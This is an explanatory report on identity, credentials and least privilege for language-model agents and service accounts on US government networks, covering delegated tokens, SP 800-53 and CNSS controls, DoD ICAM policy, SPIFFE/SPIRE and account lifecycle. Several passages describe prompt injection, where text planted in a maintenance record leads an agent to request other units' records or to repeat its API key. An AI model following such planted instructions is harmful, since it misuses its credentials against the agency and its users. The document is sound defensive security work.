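# Least privilege for language-model service accounts and other non-person entities on US government networks

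## How a language-model application gets access to government systems

A language-model agent is an application that uses a language model to choose and make calls to other software to complete a task. In a US government agency, that software might be a maintenance database, a mail server or an ordering system. Each of these already restricts who may use it, so the agent has to log in, usually through a service account, which is an account used by software rather than by a person. The federal term for the agent is non-person entity (NPE), which covers anything non-human that has a digital identity. Identity, credential and access management (ICAM) includes creating these identities, issuing their credentials and deciding what each may do.

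A backup program uses its service account to make the same calls every night, whereas an agent's calls depend on text it receives while running. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as one of two ways an agent is worse than an ordinary service account. The other is that an agent can delegate to further agents. Since nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, the permissions on its account set the outer limit of what can go wrong. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) likewise states that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine the level of risk the agent can introduce. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote that document with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and three other allied agencies.

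A hypothetical logistics assistant on a military network has three tools, which read maintenance records, query parts stock and place parts orders. Its service account can read the records of 40 units and place orders. Two of its users, a mechanic and a supply officer, may read the records of only one of those units. The supply officer may also order parts for that unit, but the mechanic may not order anything.

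### The path of a tool call

The mechanic logs in to the assistant and asks when a certain truck last had its hydraulic pump replaced. The question goes first to the runtime, the ordinary software around the model that holds the credentials and executes tool calls. The runtime sends the model the question along with a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to read or change something in another system. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has a sample in which the request consists of an identifier, the name of a weather tool, and a city and temperature unit as arguments. In the same style, and leaving out the identifier, the mechanic's question might produce this:

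```
{ "name": "read_maintenance_records",
  "input": { "unit": "17", "vehicle": "T-204" } }
```

At this point nothing has happened in the records system. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The runtime extracts the tool's name and arguments, attaches a credential, and sends an ordinary network request to the records system. The records system authenticates the caller, looks up what that caller may do, and returns either the records or a refusal. The runtime adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes another tool call or a final answer. This loop can repeat many times for a single question.

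The block of text above contains no password, no key and no mention of the mechanic. The model holds no permissions. A request for the records of all 40 units is only text until the runtime sends it, and the result then depends on the credential the runtime attaches. Instructing the model to stay within the mechanic's unit makes an improper request less likely but does not reduce the account's permissions. Adding a "user" argument for the model to fill in would not help either, because the records system would then rely on the model to identify who was asking, and the model would predict the answer from whatever text it had read.

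Tool results return to the model as text, and some of that text comes from outsiders. They can plant instructions in it for the model to follow, which security engineers call prompt injection. Anyone who can write to a maintenance record, for example, can try to influence the model's next tool call, which goes out under the assistant's credential.

The agency does not always control the runtime. For web search, web page retrieval and a few other tools, Anthropic executes the calls on its own servers and may repeat the loop several times before the customer's software receives anything. The agency's own code therefore cannot check those calls before they run. The logistics assistant's three tools are of the more usual kind, where the customer writes and runs the code that executes the calls.

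### Identification, authentication and authorization

When the request arrives, the records system handles identification, authentication and authorization separately. Identification is the caller's claim to be a particular account. Authentication is the proof of that claim, for instance with a cryptographic key that only the assistant's runtime holds. Authorization is the decision about what the proven caller may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity in a computer system that receives authorizations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability". A principal can be a person or a program.

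The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the federal government's technical security standards. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at NIST asked the public how existing identity standards should apply to agents, with separate questions on identification, authentication and authorization. On identification, they asked whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task. On authentication, they asked what counts as strong proof for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. The authorization questions are the hardest, and one of them is how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since released a summary of the comments, and its project page, *Software and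 AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as seeking more.

All three steps can work correctly and still produce the wrong result. Suppose the mechanic asks about a truck in another unit. The assistant's account name is genuine, its key is valid, and the account is allowed to read the records of 40 units, so the records system returns the file. The system correctly applied the assistant's permissions but never checked the mechanic's, because the runtime did not pass on the mechanic's login.

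*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), points out that an agent acting for a user raises two authentication problems. The target system needs proof of the agent software's identity, and it needs proof of who the user is and which permissions the user meant to delegate. The system needs both to decide whether the agent may take a particular action for that user at that time.

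### Three ways to supply the credential

The credential the runtime attaches is a design choice. The three main options are the agent's own service account, the user's login, and a token that identifies both the agent and the user.

An agent with its own service account appears to every target system as itself. South expects the most likely near-term pattern in large organisations to be a service account whose identity also includes details such as the agent's model, provider and version. A scheduled job has no user whose authority it could pass along, so its own account is the only option that makes sense. One weakness is how people usually manage these accounts. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, service accounts tend to have long-lived credentials that a developer created and embedded in a configuration file, with standing permissions that nobody reviews. The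 other weakness, which the mechanic's question exposed, is that every user of the assistant gets its account's access unless the runtime does its own checks. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own permissions for a party with no right to the result.

The agent can instead borrow the user's login. The user may give it a password, or it may run on the user's computer under the user's account, where it can do whatever the user can. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes sharing credentials with agents as already common. This solves the permissions problem in the mechanic's case, because the records system applies the mechanic's permissions and refuses access to the other unit's file. But the supply officer's login can also place orders, so an assistant using it can place one when the officer only wanted to look something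 up. The order will then appear in the logs as the officer's. Fisher and Galluzzo object mainly to this loss of accountability, and South argues that delegated authority should replace impersonation altogether.

In delegated access, the agent acts for a named user and the target system checks that user's permissions. The runtime presents an access token, a short-lived signed credential that identifies the bearer or whoever it acts for and specifies what the bearer may do. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the usual layout, in which the "sub" field identifies the user and a separate "act" field identifies the agent. The records system can refuse a request that exceeds the mechanic's permissions and log both the mechanic and the assistant. A system can also set limits that apply only to requests made through the assistant. An ordering system, for example, could accept small orders through the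 assistant but require the supply officer to enter large ones in person.

| Credential | Caller, as the records system sees it | Mechanic requests another unit's records | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own service account | The assistant | Succeeds, unless the runtime stops it | The assistant |
| User's login | The mechanic | Fails | The mechanic |
| Token naming both | The assistant, acting for the mechanic | Fails, if the system checks the mechanic's permissions | Both |

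In principle, the token is the obvious choice from the table, but the target system must be able to read it and hold permissions for each user. Many older systems do neither. South suggests a gateway that accepts the detailed token and exchanges it for the simple key that an older system requires. The assistant can then connect, but the older system again receives every request from a single caller, so the gateway has to do any check on the mechanic.

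An agency can also combine these arrangements in one agent. The logistics assistant could query parts stock under its own account and read maintenance records under a delegated token. Agencies can also limit how long an identity lasts. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes identities that belong to a user, an agent, and a single task or session. An identity for one task expires soon after the task ends, along with its permissions.

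### Least privilege

The rule for how much any of these credentials should allow comes from the same 1975 paper. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They expected this to limit the damage from an accident or error, and to reduce the number of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example.

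The backup program does the same job every night, so its least set of privileges is a fixed list. The logistics assistant's job varies with the request. Answering the mechanic takes read access to one unit's records, while serving the supply officer takes the same access plus the right to order for that unit. Because the service account has to cover whatever any user might properly ask for, it has access to 40 units' records and the power to order. Each permission is necessary for some user, but nearly all of them are unnecessary for any one request. An agency can therefore give the account the least privilege that the application needs and still exceed, on every call, what the task needs.

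The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give examples of overly broad permissions, including a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

### The rules that apply

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST SP 800-53) includes least privilege in its catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. The catalogue groups controls into families and gives each one a short code. AC-2 covers managing accounts, AC-6 covers least privilege, and IA-9 covers identifying and authenticating services. Many controls have optional enhancements. AC-6 has ten, including reviewing users' privileges and logging the use of privileged functions.

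Each system implements only some of the controls in the SP 800-53 catalogue. An agency first rates the system by the harm that would follow if its information leaked, was changed without authorization or became unavailable. The rating, which for civilian systems is low, moderate or high, determines the baseline, meaning the set of controls the system needs by default. The agency then tailors the baseline, adding controls and dropping others with a written justification. A control outside the baseline does not apply until the agency adds it, so a suitable control can appear in SP 800-53 without applying to a given agent.

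Before the system goes into use, a senior official reviews the evidence on its controls, accepts the remaining risk and signs an authorization to operate (SP 800-53, control CA-6). Unlike the authorization discussed above, this one lets the agency switch the assistant on but gives it no access to maintenance records. Whoever runs the records system decides whether to grant that access. The official accepts the risk of a particular system, so if the assistant could only read records at the time of signing, adding a tool for placing orders changes what the official agreed to.

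Different bodies set the rules for different systems. Civilian agencies follow NIST's standards, policy from the Office of Management and Budget, and binding directives from CISA. National security systems, which include all systems for classified information, follow the Committee on National Security Systems, which draws its own baselines from the same SP 800-53 catalogue. The Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, issues instructions for its own systems and uses the committee's baselines. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar division in President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which assigned national security systems to the committee, put DoD systems under a separate task, and called for binding directives for civilian systems.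 The logistics assistant belongs to DoD, but that alone does not make it a national security system. The statutory definition includes systems critical to military missions but exempts routine business applications, such as logistics. If the assistant handled classified records, it would be a national security system despite that exemption.

The joint guidance from CISA and allies including the Australian Signals Directorate is not binding, but it is stricter than the rules that are. It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Looking up parts stock probably qualifies, but buying parts is harder to fit under that description.

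NIST is working on overlays, which are selections of SP 800-53 controls adapted to a particular technology. In an executive order of September 29, 2026, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for artificial intelligence, so in October NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026). NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents, but the outline it released for discussion in January 2026 covers predictive AI. For now, an official who has to authorize the logistics assistant judges its service account against NIST's controls for accounts in general.

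## Giving the software an identity and a credential

Before anyone can decide what the logistics assistant may read or order, the records system needs a name for it and a way to check that a caller using that name is genuine. A new employee shows identity documents to the security office and receives an ID card. Software has no such documents, and a copy of a program is identical to the original, so the assistant's identity consists of the record the agency makes when it installs the program and a secret that only the genuine program should hold.

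### From registration to revocation

The agency first enters the assistant in a register, under a name that no other software uses. A useful entry also gives the assistant's purpose, the server it runs on and the systems it connects to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend denying access to any agent or key not in the register, and periodically comparing the register with the agents that are running. The comparison can reveal unregistered agents, which nobody approved, and entries with no running agent, whose unused credentials may still work.

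Next, the agency names a human sponsor, because software cannot sign for a credential or report that it has lost one. The sponsor confirms that the name belongs to this software, requests the credential and is responsible for it afterwards. When the sponsor changes jobs, someone else has to take over so that people know whom to contact if a key is stolen.

The credential can be a secret string or a public-key certificate. For a certificate, the assistant's runtime generates a private key and a mathematically linked public key. It keeps the private key and sends the public key and the assistant's name to a certificate authority, a service that other systems trust to verify identities. After approving the sponsor's request, the authority signs a certificate, a short file that ties the name to the public key and includes an expiry date. Anyone may read the certificate, but the private key must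 stay secret.

The runtime uses the certificate each time it connects to the records system, in an exchange called mutual TLS. Both sides prove their identity, whereas on an ordinary secure website usually only the site does. The runtime first checks the records system's certificate. It then presents the assistant's certificate and uses the private key to sign data unique to this connection. The records system verifies the signature with the public key, checks that the certificate came from an authority it trusts and is still valid, and matches the name in the certificate to a service account. An eavesdropper who recorded the exchange could not reuse the signature, because each connection needs a new one.

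The agency also has to retire credentials. Rotation replaces a key on a schedule, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful if the theft goes undetected. Revocation cancels a credential early, for example after a theft. A certificate authority publishes a list of revoked certificates or answers queries about individual ones, but if the records system does not check, it will accept a revoked certificate until the expiry date. Revoking a certificate does not disable the service account, which may have other credentials.

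### What federal policy requires

Federal policy required most of this before language-model agents came into use. In May 2019, Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-19-17 directed agencies to manage the full life cycle of digital identities for devices, non-person entities (NPEs) and automated technologies such as robotic process automation and AI. Agencies had to make each identity distinguishable and auditable, manage it consistently, and have ways to issue, update, revoke and destroy its credentials. The memorandum does not specify whether the identity of an "AI" belongs to a model, an application or a running copy, so agencies deploying agents now have to decide.

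The more specific requirement is IA-9 in the SP 800-53 catalogue. According to myctrl.tools' *IA-9 Service Identification and Authentication*, an agency must "uniquely identify and authenticate" the services and applications it has listed before they communicate with devices, users or other software. The examples include an application that queries a database, which is most of what the logistics assistant does. The control also allows a separate service to do the authentication and pass on its decision, so the records system does not have to examine certificates itself.

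The previous version of the catalogue, which CSF Tools' *IA-9* reproduces, required agencies to identify and authenticate services but did not include the word "uniquely". That word matters if three agents on one server share a key. The records system can confirm that a call came from one of the three, but not which one. If one agent leaks the key, revoking it also cuts off the other two.

IA-9 covers only the services and applications that the agency lists, so an agency could adopt the control, list its web servers and databases, and leave out the assistant.

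IA-5, authenticator management, applies to services as well as people. SP 800-53 uses "authenticator" for anything that proves an identity, such as a password, key or certificate. Under IA-5, the agency verifies who or what is receiving an authenticator, makes sure the authenticator is strong enough for its use, and protects it from disclosure. The agency also replaces authenticators at intervals it sets for each type, or when events it has specified occur, and has procedures for lost and compromised ones.

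An optional enhancement, IA-5(7), prohibits unencrypted static authenticators in applications, scripts and other stored files. It targets the common habit of putting a service account's key in a configuration file. Scrambling the key is not enough, because NIST counts a secret as unencrypted if a program can use it as stored.

### Where the requirements apply by default

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B) gives the default selection of controls for civilian systems. None of its baselines includes IA-9, not even the one for high-impact systems. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) starts from NIST's selection and, in its Instruction 1253 (CNSS, 2022), adds IA-9 at every level of confidentiality and integrity. It cites insider threats and advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time).

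| Control | NIST baselines | CNSS baselines |
|---|---|---|
| IA-3, authenticating devices | Moderate and High | All confidentiality and integrity levels |
| IA-5, managing authenticators | Low, Moderate and High | All confidentiality and integrity levels |
| IA-5(2), public-key authentication | Moderate and High | Moderate and High for confidentiality and integrity |
| IA-5(7), no unencrypted static authenticators in stored files | None | All confidentiality levels |
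| IA-9, authenticating services | None | All confidentiality and integrity levels |

A civilian agency running its own version of the assistant on a moderate-impact system would therefore have to authenticate devices, such as the server, and manage any credential the assistant used. By default, it would not have to give the assistant an identity separate from other software on that server, or keep the assistant's key out of a configuration file. Most databases require some login anyway, so this gap is more likely to lead to a shared or badly stored credential than to no credential.

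The agency can close the gap by adding IA-9 and IA-5(7) when it tailors the baseline, and by naming the assistant among the services IA-9 covers. The Office of Management and Budget's 2019 memorandum is a reason to do so, because it calls for distinguishable identities and a shared key does not provide one. But assessors generally test the controls in the system's security plan, so an agency that leaves IA-9 out may pass its assessment without anyone asking how the records system tells the assistant apart from other callers.

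DoD's position is harder to work out because the department also sorts cloud systems by impact level. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025), a Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) guide for organisations that put systems in the cloud, defines level 5 as sensitive unclassified information that needs additional protection, including unclassified national security systems. Level 6 is information classified up to Secret. The unofficial reference site myctrl.tools marks IA-9 as applying at both levels, but DISA's guide does not list IA-9 among the controls it adds for cloud systems at either level.

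The CNSS baselines provide better support for that mark. In its requirements for cloud providers, DoD (2025) assesses level 6 services on its own premises against the CNSS High controls, among others, and holds cloud services it owns to the appropriate CNSS baselines. Those baselines include IA-9, so the control applies to these services even though DISA's guide does not name it. The case for applying IA-9 is weaker for a commercial level 5 service that hosts no national security system, because it rests mainly on the unofficial mark. The owner of such a service would need to settle whether IA-9 applies with the official who authorizes it.

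DoD uses the CNSS baselines for its own systems, so IA-9 applies by default to the logistics assistant but not to an otherwise identical assistant at a civilian agency. The loophole remains for both, because CNSS also lets each organisation decide which services IA-9 covers.

Under IA-5, CNSS requires organisations to change passwords at least every 180 days. The entry gives no interval for certificates or other keys, so organisations set those themselves.

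### How DoD treats non-person entities

DoD's *Identity, Credential, and Access Management (ICAM) Strategy* (2020) covers both people and non-person entities, with access depending on each one's identity and attributes. It applies to unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks, including systems that contractors operate and those in commercial clouds.

According to the strategy, an NPE may need access to information for its own work, as a search engine does, or as a "surrogate for a person", such as a back-end system collecting data for a logged-in user. The logistics assistant needs access for both reasons. It might check parts stock overnight for its own planning and then fetch a maintenance record for the mechanic. Its certificate would be the same in both cases, so the records system cannot use the certificate alone to distinguish the two kinds of request.

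DoD's main credential is the public-key certificate. In 1998 the department set up its public key infrastructure (PKI), the certificate authorities and procedures that issue and check certificates. By 2020 it served about 4.5 million users and many devices. People carry their private keys on the Common Access Card, the department's ID card. For an NPE, a human sponsor requests the certificate and takes on the duties that cardholders have for their own cards. DoD Instruction 8520.02 contains the department's policy on public-key certificates, and DISA applies it to cloud systems at levels 4, 5 and 6.

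An NPE certificate works as described above, with DoD's certificate authorities vouching for the name. The records system has to trust those authorities and be able to check for revoked certificates. DISA requires the owners of cloud systems to set up an encrypted connection to the department's revocation services on its unclassified or Secret network. Server certificates usually contain the machine's network name. If the assistant shares a server with other agents and uses the server's certificate, the records system can identify the machine that called but not the agent.

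It is harder to decide where to keep a software agent's private key than a person's. In 2006, after security incidents involving private keys stored in software, DoD ordered most systems to use hardware-based credentials and discouraged software keys. A person can put a card in a reader, but an agent may run on a virtual machine that moves between physical servers. For an agent, an agency can use a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. If the agency stores the key in a file, anyone who can copy the file can pose as the agent.

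The strategy also acknowledged that DoD systems used certificates unevenly. The department had made PKI its primary means of authentication but had not required new systems to support it. Some commercial cloud providers were unable or unwilling to accept DoD certificates. Each system that did accept them had to find the relevant name in the certificate and match it to an account, and this failed if the certificate had an unexpected format. An agent that connects to several systems may run into all of these problems, which gives developers an incentive to fall back on a password or key that every system accepts.

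More recent policy still prefers certificates. Federal News Network's *DoD memo’s use cases clarify mission impact of new policies* describes a new memo on multifactor authentication that requires PKI where available and allows approved passkeys in some other cases. The memo's use cases concern people, including foreign partners who have no Common Access Card. Passkeys are of little use to an agent running unattended, because someone usually has to touch or unlock a device to use one.

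### The plan for the Secret network

On August 5, 2025, DoD's *Implementation of Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (2025) ordered a single, centrally managed ICAM service for the department's Secret network and made DISA responsible for running it. The department's components, such as the military services, must connect their systems and applications by September 2027. They had 180 days to submit plans, until the start of February 2026, and must report progress every month. They may keep their own ICAM services only for tactical needs that the central service cannot meet, and those services must still connect to it. Anyone who cannot comply must request an exception.

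If the logistics assistant ran on the Secret network, it would have to join because it is an application. It could then rely on the central service to log in the mechanic and the supply officer. The assistant also needs its own identity to call the records system, but the memo does not cover this and mentions neither NPEs nor AI. The memo relies on the Defense Manpower Data Center for identity checks and credentials, and the center's records cover military, civilian and contractor personnel.

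A shared identity service could still make agents easier to manage. If every system on the network relied on it for identities, the agency could register the assistant once and revoke its access once. How much DoD benefits from this by 2027 depends on whether it enrols software as well as people.

### What a thief gains from each credential

Agencies can give an agent several kinds of credential, which differ mainly in what a thief has to copy and how long the copy remains useful.

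A static API key is a long random string that the runtime includes in every request. It is easy to set up, but anyone who has the string can use it, usually from any computer that can reach the target system. Someone who steals the key has all of the service account's permissions until the key is replaced, and the log records the thief's actions under the assistant's name. Copies of the key may sit in configuration files, source code, backups or logs of past requests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn in particular about keys that are static, poorly protected or shared between agents.

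An agent can also expose the key. If one of the assistant's tools can read files on its own server, text planted in a maintenance record might lead the model to open the configuration file and repeat the key in its answer. Administrators can prevent this by denying the tools access to the file, or by keeping the key in a separate program that attaches it to outgoing requests, so the model and its tools never handle it.

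A certificate is harder to abuse because the private key never crosses the network. Someone who records the traffic or copies the certificate gains nothing. But someone who copies the private key from the server's disk is in nearly the same position as the thief with the API key, until the certificate expires or the agency revokes it. If the key is in a hardware module, an intruder cannot copy it but can use it while controlling the runtime.

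Short-lived workload identities make a copied credential less useful because it soon expires. A workload is a running piece of software. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving workloads cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE and SPIRE together as one possible way for agencies to identify and authenticate agents.

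SPIRE removes the need to give a program its first secret by hand. Administrators write a rule that assigns the assistant's name to software with certain properties, such as a particular container image and operating-system account. A SPIRE program on each server first proves the server's identity to a central SPIRE service. When the assistant's runtime requests a credential, the local program looks up the runtime's properties through the operating system and compares them with the rule. If they match, the runtime receives a certificate and private key. These last one hour by default, and SPIRE renews them automatically before they expire.

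| Credential | What the thief needs | How long the theft is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | A copy of the key | Until someone replaces it |
| Certificate, private key in a file | A copy of the private key | Until expiry, or revocation if the target system checks |
| Certificate, private key in hardware | Control of the runtime | As long as the control lasts |
| SPIRE certificate | A copy of the current private key | Up to an hour by default |

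If an agency replaces an API key every 180 days, the CNSS limit for passwords, a thief who copies the key at a random moment can use it for another 90 days on average. SPIRE's credentials expire after an hour by default, so a thief could use a stolen one for an hour at most. The shorter lifetime matters most when nobody notices the theft, because the agency then has no reason to revoke the credential early.

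Short certificate lifetimes do much less against an intruder who stays on the server, because SPIRE keeps renewing the certificate for any process that matches its rule, including one the intruder controls. If an agent has a tool that runs code inside the runtime's own container, that code may also qualify for the runtime's identity because it may have the same properties. An agency can run such tools in a separate container under another account. SPIRE also depends on its central service and its rules, and anyone who can change the rules can give the assistant's name to other software.

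The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors favour short-lived credentials over static secrets and advise agencies to let the credentials expire when a job is complete. For high-impact actions, they recommend issuing credentials only when needed and requiring fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. If the assistant had to prove its identity again for each parts order, an intruder who took over a connection opened earlier could not use it to place orders, although an intruder who controlled the runtime could still produce the proof.

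A certificate that lasts an hour requires a renewal service that works every hour, and an outage of that service can lock out every agent that depends on it. Older systems may accept only a password or API key. An agency can keep that credential in a secure store and replace it often, but the copy in use is still as useful to a thief as any other static credential.

### What the identity should refer to

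"The assistant" could mean the model, the runtime, the deployed application or a single run. Booth and colleagues asked which details an agent's identity needs and whether agencies should tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The choice determines what an agency can revoke and what it can learn from its logs.

A model version makes a poor principal because the same model may serve many applications that can have entirely different tools and permissions, and because a model cannot hold a private key. The version is still worth recording, since a new one may behave differently when given the same instructions. If a vendor runs the model on its own servers, the agency may have to rely on the vendor to report which version it ran.

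The runtime can hold a key, and in practice a certificate authenticates the runtime, but one runtime may host several agents. If the logistics assistant shares its runtime with a personnel assistant and both use one certificate, the records system cannot give them different permissions or revoke one without the other. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend making each agent a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates.

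The most practical unit to register is the deployed agent, which consists of the runtime, model version, standing instructions and tools. An official examines roughly the same components before authorizing the system. A sponsor can answer for the agent, and its permissions can match its purpose. The agency then has to decide which changes require a new review. Replacing the model requires one, but correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions probably does not.

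Giving each run its own identity provides more detail, because an investigator can then find every call that followed from the mechanic's question. But if the assistant handles 2,000 questions a day, no sponsor could approve a new identity for each one, so software would have to create them under rules that people approved earlier.

The agency can combine these options by registering the deployed agent and assigning it to a sponsor, recording the model version as an attribute, and giving each run an identifier linked to the agent. The records system would then grant permissions to an identity that rarely changes, while the logs would distinguish individual runs. If the agent starts other agents, each also needs its own identity, or its calls will appear under the parent's name.

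### What a valid certificate proves

A valid certificate and a correct signature show that the caller controls the private key that the certificate authority linked to the assistant's name. The records system infers from this that the caller is the assistant. That inference is unreliable if someone else has the key, and even when the caller is the assistant, the certificate and signature don't show why it made the call.

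Suppose a prompt injection in the maintenance record for truck T-204 leads the model to request the records of every other unit. The runtime sends those requests over its usual connection with its usual certificate. Every authentication check succeeds because the software is genuine and its key has not been stolen. An attacker who can redirect the agent this way does not need to steal its credential.

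The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. This catches problems that an ordinary certificate misses, such as an intruder replacing the runtime with an altered copy. In the T-204 case the code is unmodified, so the agent would also pass attestation. Attestation of the agency's runtime does not cover a model that runs on a vendor's servers.

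Their guidance recommends mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that the caller cannot later deny having made a call, but the protocol alone does not ensure this. It authenticates the two ends of a connection without leaving a signature on each request that an investigator could show to a third party. Signing individual commands, which the guidance recommends separately, comes closer. Even so, a signature on a parts order would show that the assistant's key signed it but would not show whether the supply officer wanted the parts.

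The other controls depend on authentication. The records system cannot limit the assistant to certain units unless it can distinguish the assistant from other callers, and if callers share a key, an investigator cannot use it to determine which one made an improper request. But a genuine identity can also conceal misuse, because monitoring software may treat calls from a familiar account as normal.

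### NIST's project and the intelligence community's proposal

Agencies do not yet have a federal standard specifically for agent identity. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed starting from existing standards. Besides SPIFFE, they listed the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across many systems. An agency could use it to remove the assistant's identity from the records, stock and ordering systems together. They limited the proposed project to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they use. They left agents from untrusted outside sources for later work.

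The comment period ran from February 5 to April 2, 2026, and NIST received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on November 10, still called the demonstration project "planned". NIST intends to produce a practice guide based on working examples that it builds in its laboratory with commercial products. The guide would help an agency that had already decided to give its agents separate identities, but it would not add IA-9 to the civilian baselines.

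The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published their guidance sooner, and CISA (2026) announced it in the United States on May 1. It gives agencies the most detailed identity recommendations for agents so far, including the register, separate keys and attestation described above.

The US intelligence agencies have proposed giving people, devices and AI agents each a "digital birth certificate", a verifiable identity that begins when the agency creates or enrols them. *The Intelligence Community Is Building ‘Digital Birth Certificates’ for AI Agents* (Hayes, 2026) relays a Breaking Defense report on remarks by Douglas Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer. Cossa said that agents need broad access to work independently, which conflicts with the agencies' practice of granting as little access as possible, and that a common identity system has to come first.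 The agencies currently have no shared identity system for non-human users.

Pilots of the wider identity service were planned to begin in autumn 2026. Hayes's account does not specify the certificates' technical format or who would issue or revoke them. A record made when an agent is created could establish which agency built it and who was responsible for it. But the agent may later get a new model, instructions and tools, so other agencies would also need a current record of those changes before relying on the original certificate.

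## Opening, owning, reviewing and closing the account

After verifying the assistant's name, the records system looks up the service account under that name to see what the assistant may do. AC-2, the account management control in SP 800-53, governs the account from the decision to allow it until its removal. The control covers every kind of account and lists service accounts among its examples. But several of its steps depend on events in a person's career, such as a transfer or a resignation, so an agency has to decide which events to use instead for software.

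### What the agency writes down

AC-2 leaves most of the details to the agency, including who approves an account and how often someone reviews it. For the logistics assistant, the agency might record the following.

| AC-2 step | Possible entry for the logistics assistant |
|---|---|
| Permitted account types | Service accounts for registered agents; no guest accounts |
| Account manager | A named administrator in the supply branch, and a deputy |
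| Approval | Owners of the records, stock and ordering systems |
| Privileges | Read maintenance records of units 1 to 40; read parts stock; place parts orders |
| Monitoring | Daily report of calls, refusals and orders |
| Notice to the account manager | Within one day if the sponsor leaves, the tools change or the assistant retires |
| Review | Every 90 days, and after any change of model or tools |
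| Removal | Disable on retirement; delete 30 days later |

NIST suggests that agencies may want to prohibit some account types because of their risk, including shared, guest and temporary accounts. An agency that bans all temporary accounts cannot use them for agents that run for a single task.

The sponsor is responsible for the assistant and its credential, while the account manager maintains the assistant's account in the records system. One person could do both jobs, but if that person left, there might be nobody who knew what the account was for.

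The privileges need to be specific enough for a reviewer to check. "Logistics support" could cover almost anything, whereas "read maintenance records of units 1 to 40" corresponds to a setting in the records system. AC-2 also makes access depend on the system's intended use. If the entry for intended use is "answers questions from maintenance and supply staff, no bulk export", the reviewer can compare it with the logs.

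An agent's tools can change without anyone requesting a new account. Suppose a developer adds a tool that emails maintenance summaries to contractors. The assistant already has permission to read the records, so the owner of the records system receives no request, even though the records can now leave the network. AC-2 requires notice to the account manager when system usage or need-to-know changes "for an individual", which an agency could take to exclude software. The table entry therefore mentions tools explicitly. To enforce it, the agency can configure the runtime to reject any tool not on an approved list, and let only the account manager change the list.

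### Closing an account when nobody leaves

When an employee leaves, the personnel office records the departure, and AC-2 requires the agency to align account management with that process. Nothing similar happens when an agent falls out of use. Its account may keep working after its pilot project runs out of money or its users switch to another tool.

An enhancement, AC-2(3), requires the agency to disable an account within a set time if the account has expired, violates policy, has been inactive for a set period, or no longer has an associated user or individual.

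Automatic expiry probably suits agents best. If the assistant's account expires every six months unless the sponsor renews it, a forgotten assistant loses its access without anyone having to notice it. Working agents will occasionally lose access too because a sponsor forgets to renew, so the deputy should also receive the reminders.

Inactivity is a less reliable sign that an account is no longer needed. Many services log in every few minutes to test a connection, which can make an abandoned agent's account look busy. The agency should count only calls that serve a user's question or a scheduled job as activity. An agent that prepares an annual inventory can look abandoned while still in use, so it needs an inactivity limit longer than a year.

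The assistant's only lasting link to a person is its sponsor. When the sponsor leaves, the agency could have the deputy take over immediately and close the account if no permanent sponsor accepts it within 14 days. Someone would then remain responsible for the account, and staff in 40 units would not lose the assistant the day the sponsor left, as they would if the agency disabled the account at once.

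### Accounts for agents that run for minutes

Suppose the assistant starts 300 helper agents a day, one for each large parts search, and each runs for four minutes. AC-2(8), on dynamic account management, covers software that creates and deactivates accounts as needed, including accounts for previously unknown entities. NIST expects agencies to plan the trust relationships and business rules for these accounts. The account manager could approve a single rule allowing the assistant to create helper accounts that can read parts stock, cannot place orders and expire after 15 minutes.

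With the 15-minute expiry, an average of about three accounts would be open at any moment, compared with about 10,500 working accounts belonging to finished helpers if the agency relied on a 35-day inactivity limit. AC-2(2) requires the agency to remove or disable temporary accounts automatically after a period it sets. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists automated support for account management, AC-2(1), in the moderate and high baselines, so the agency should already have some software for this on civilian systems in those baselines.

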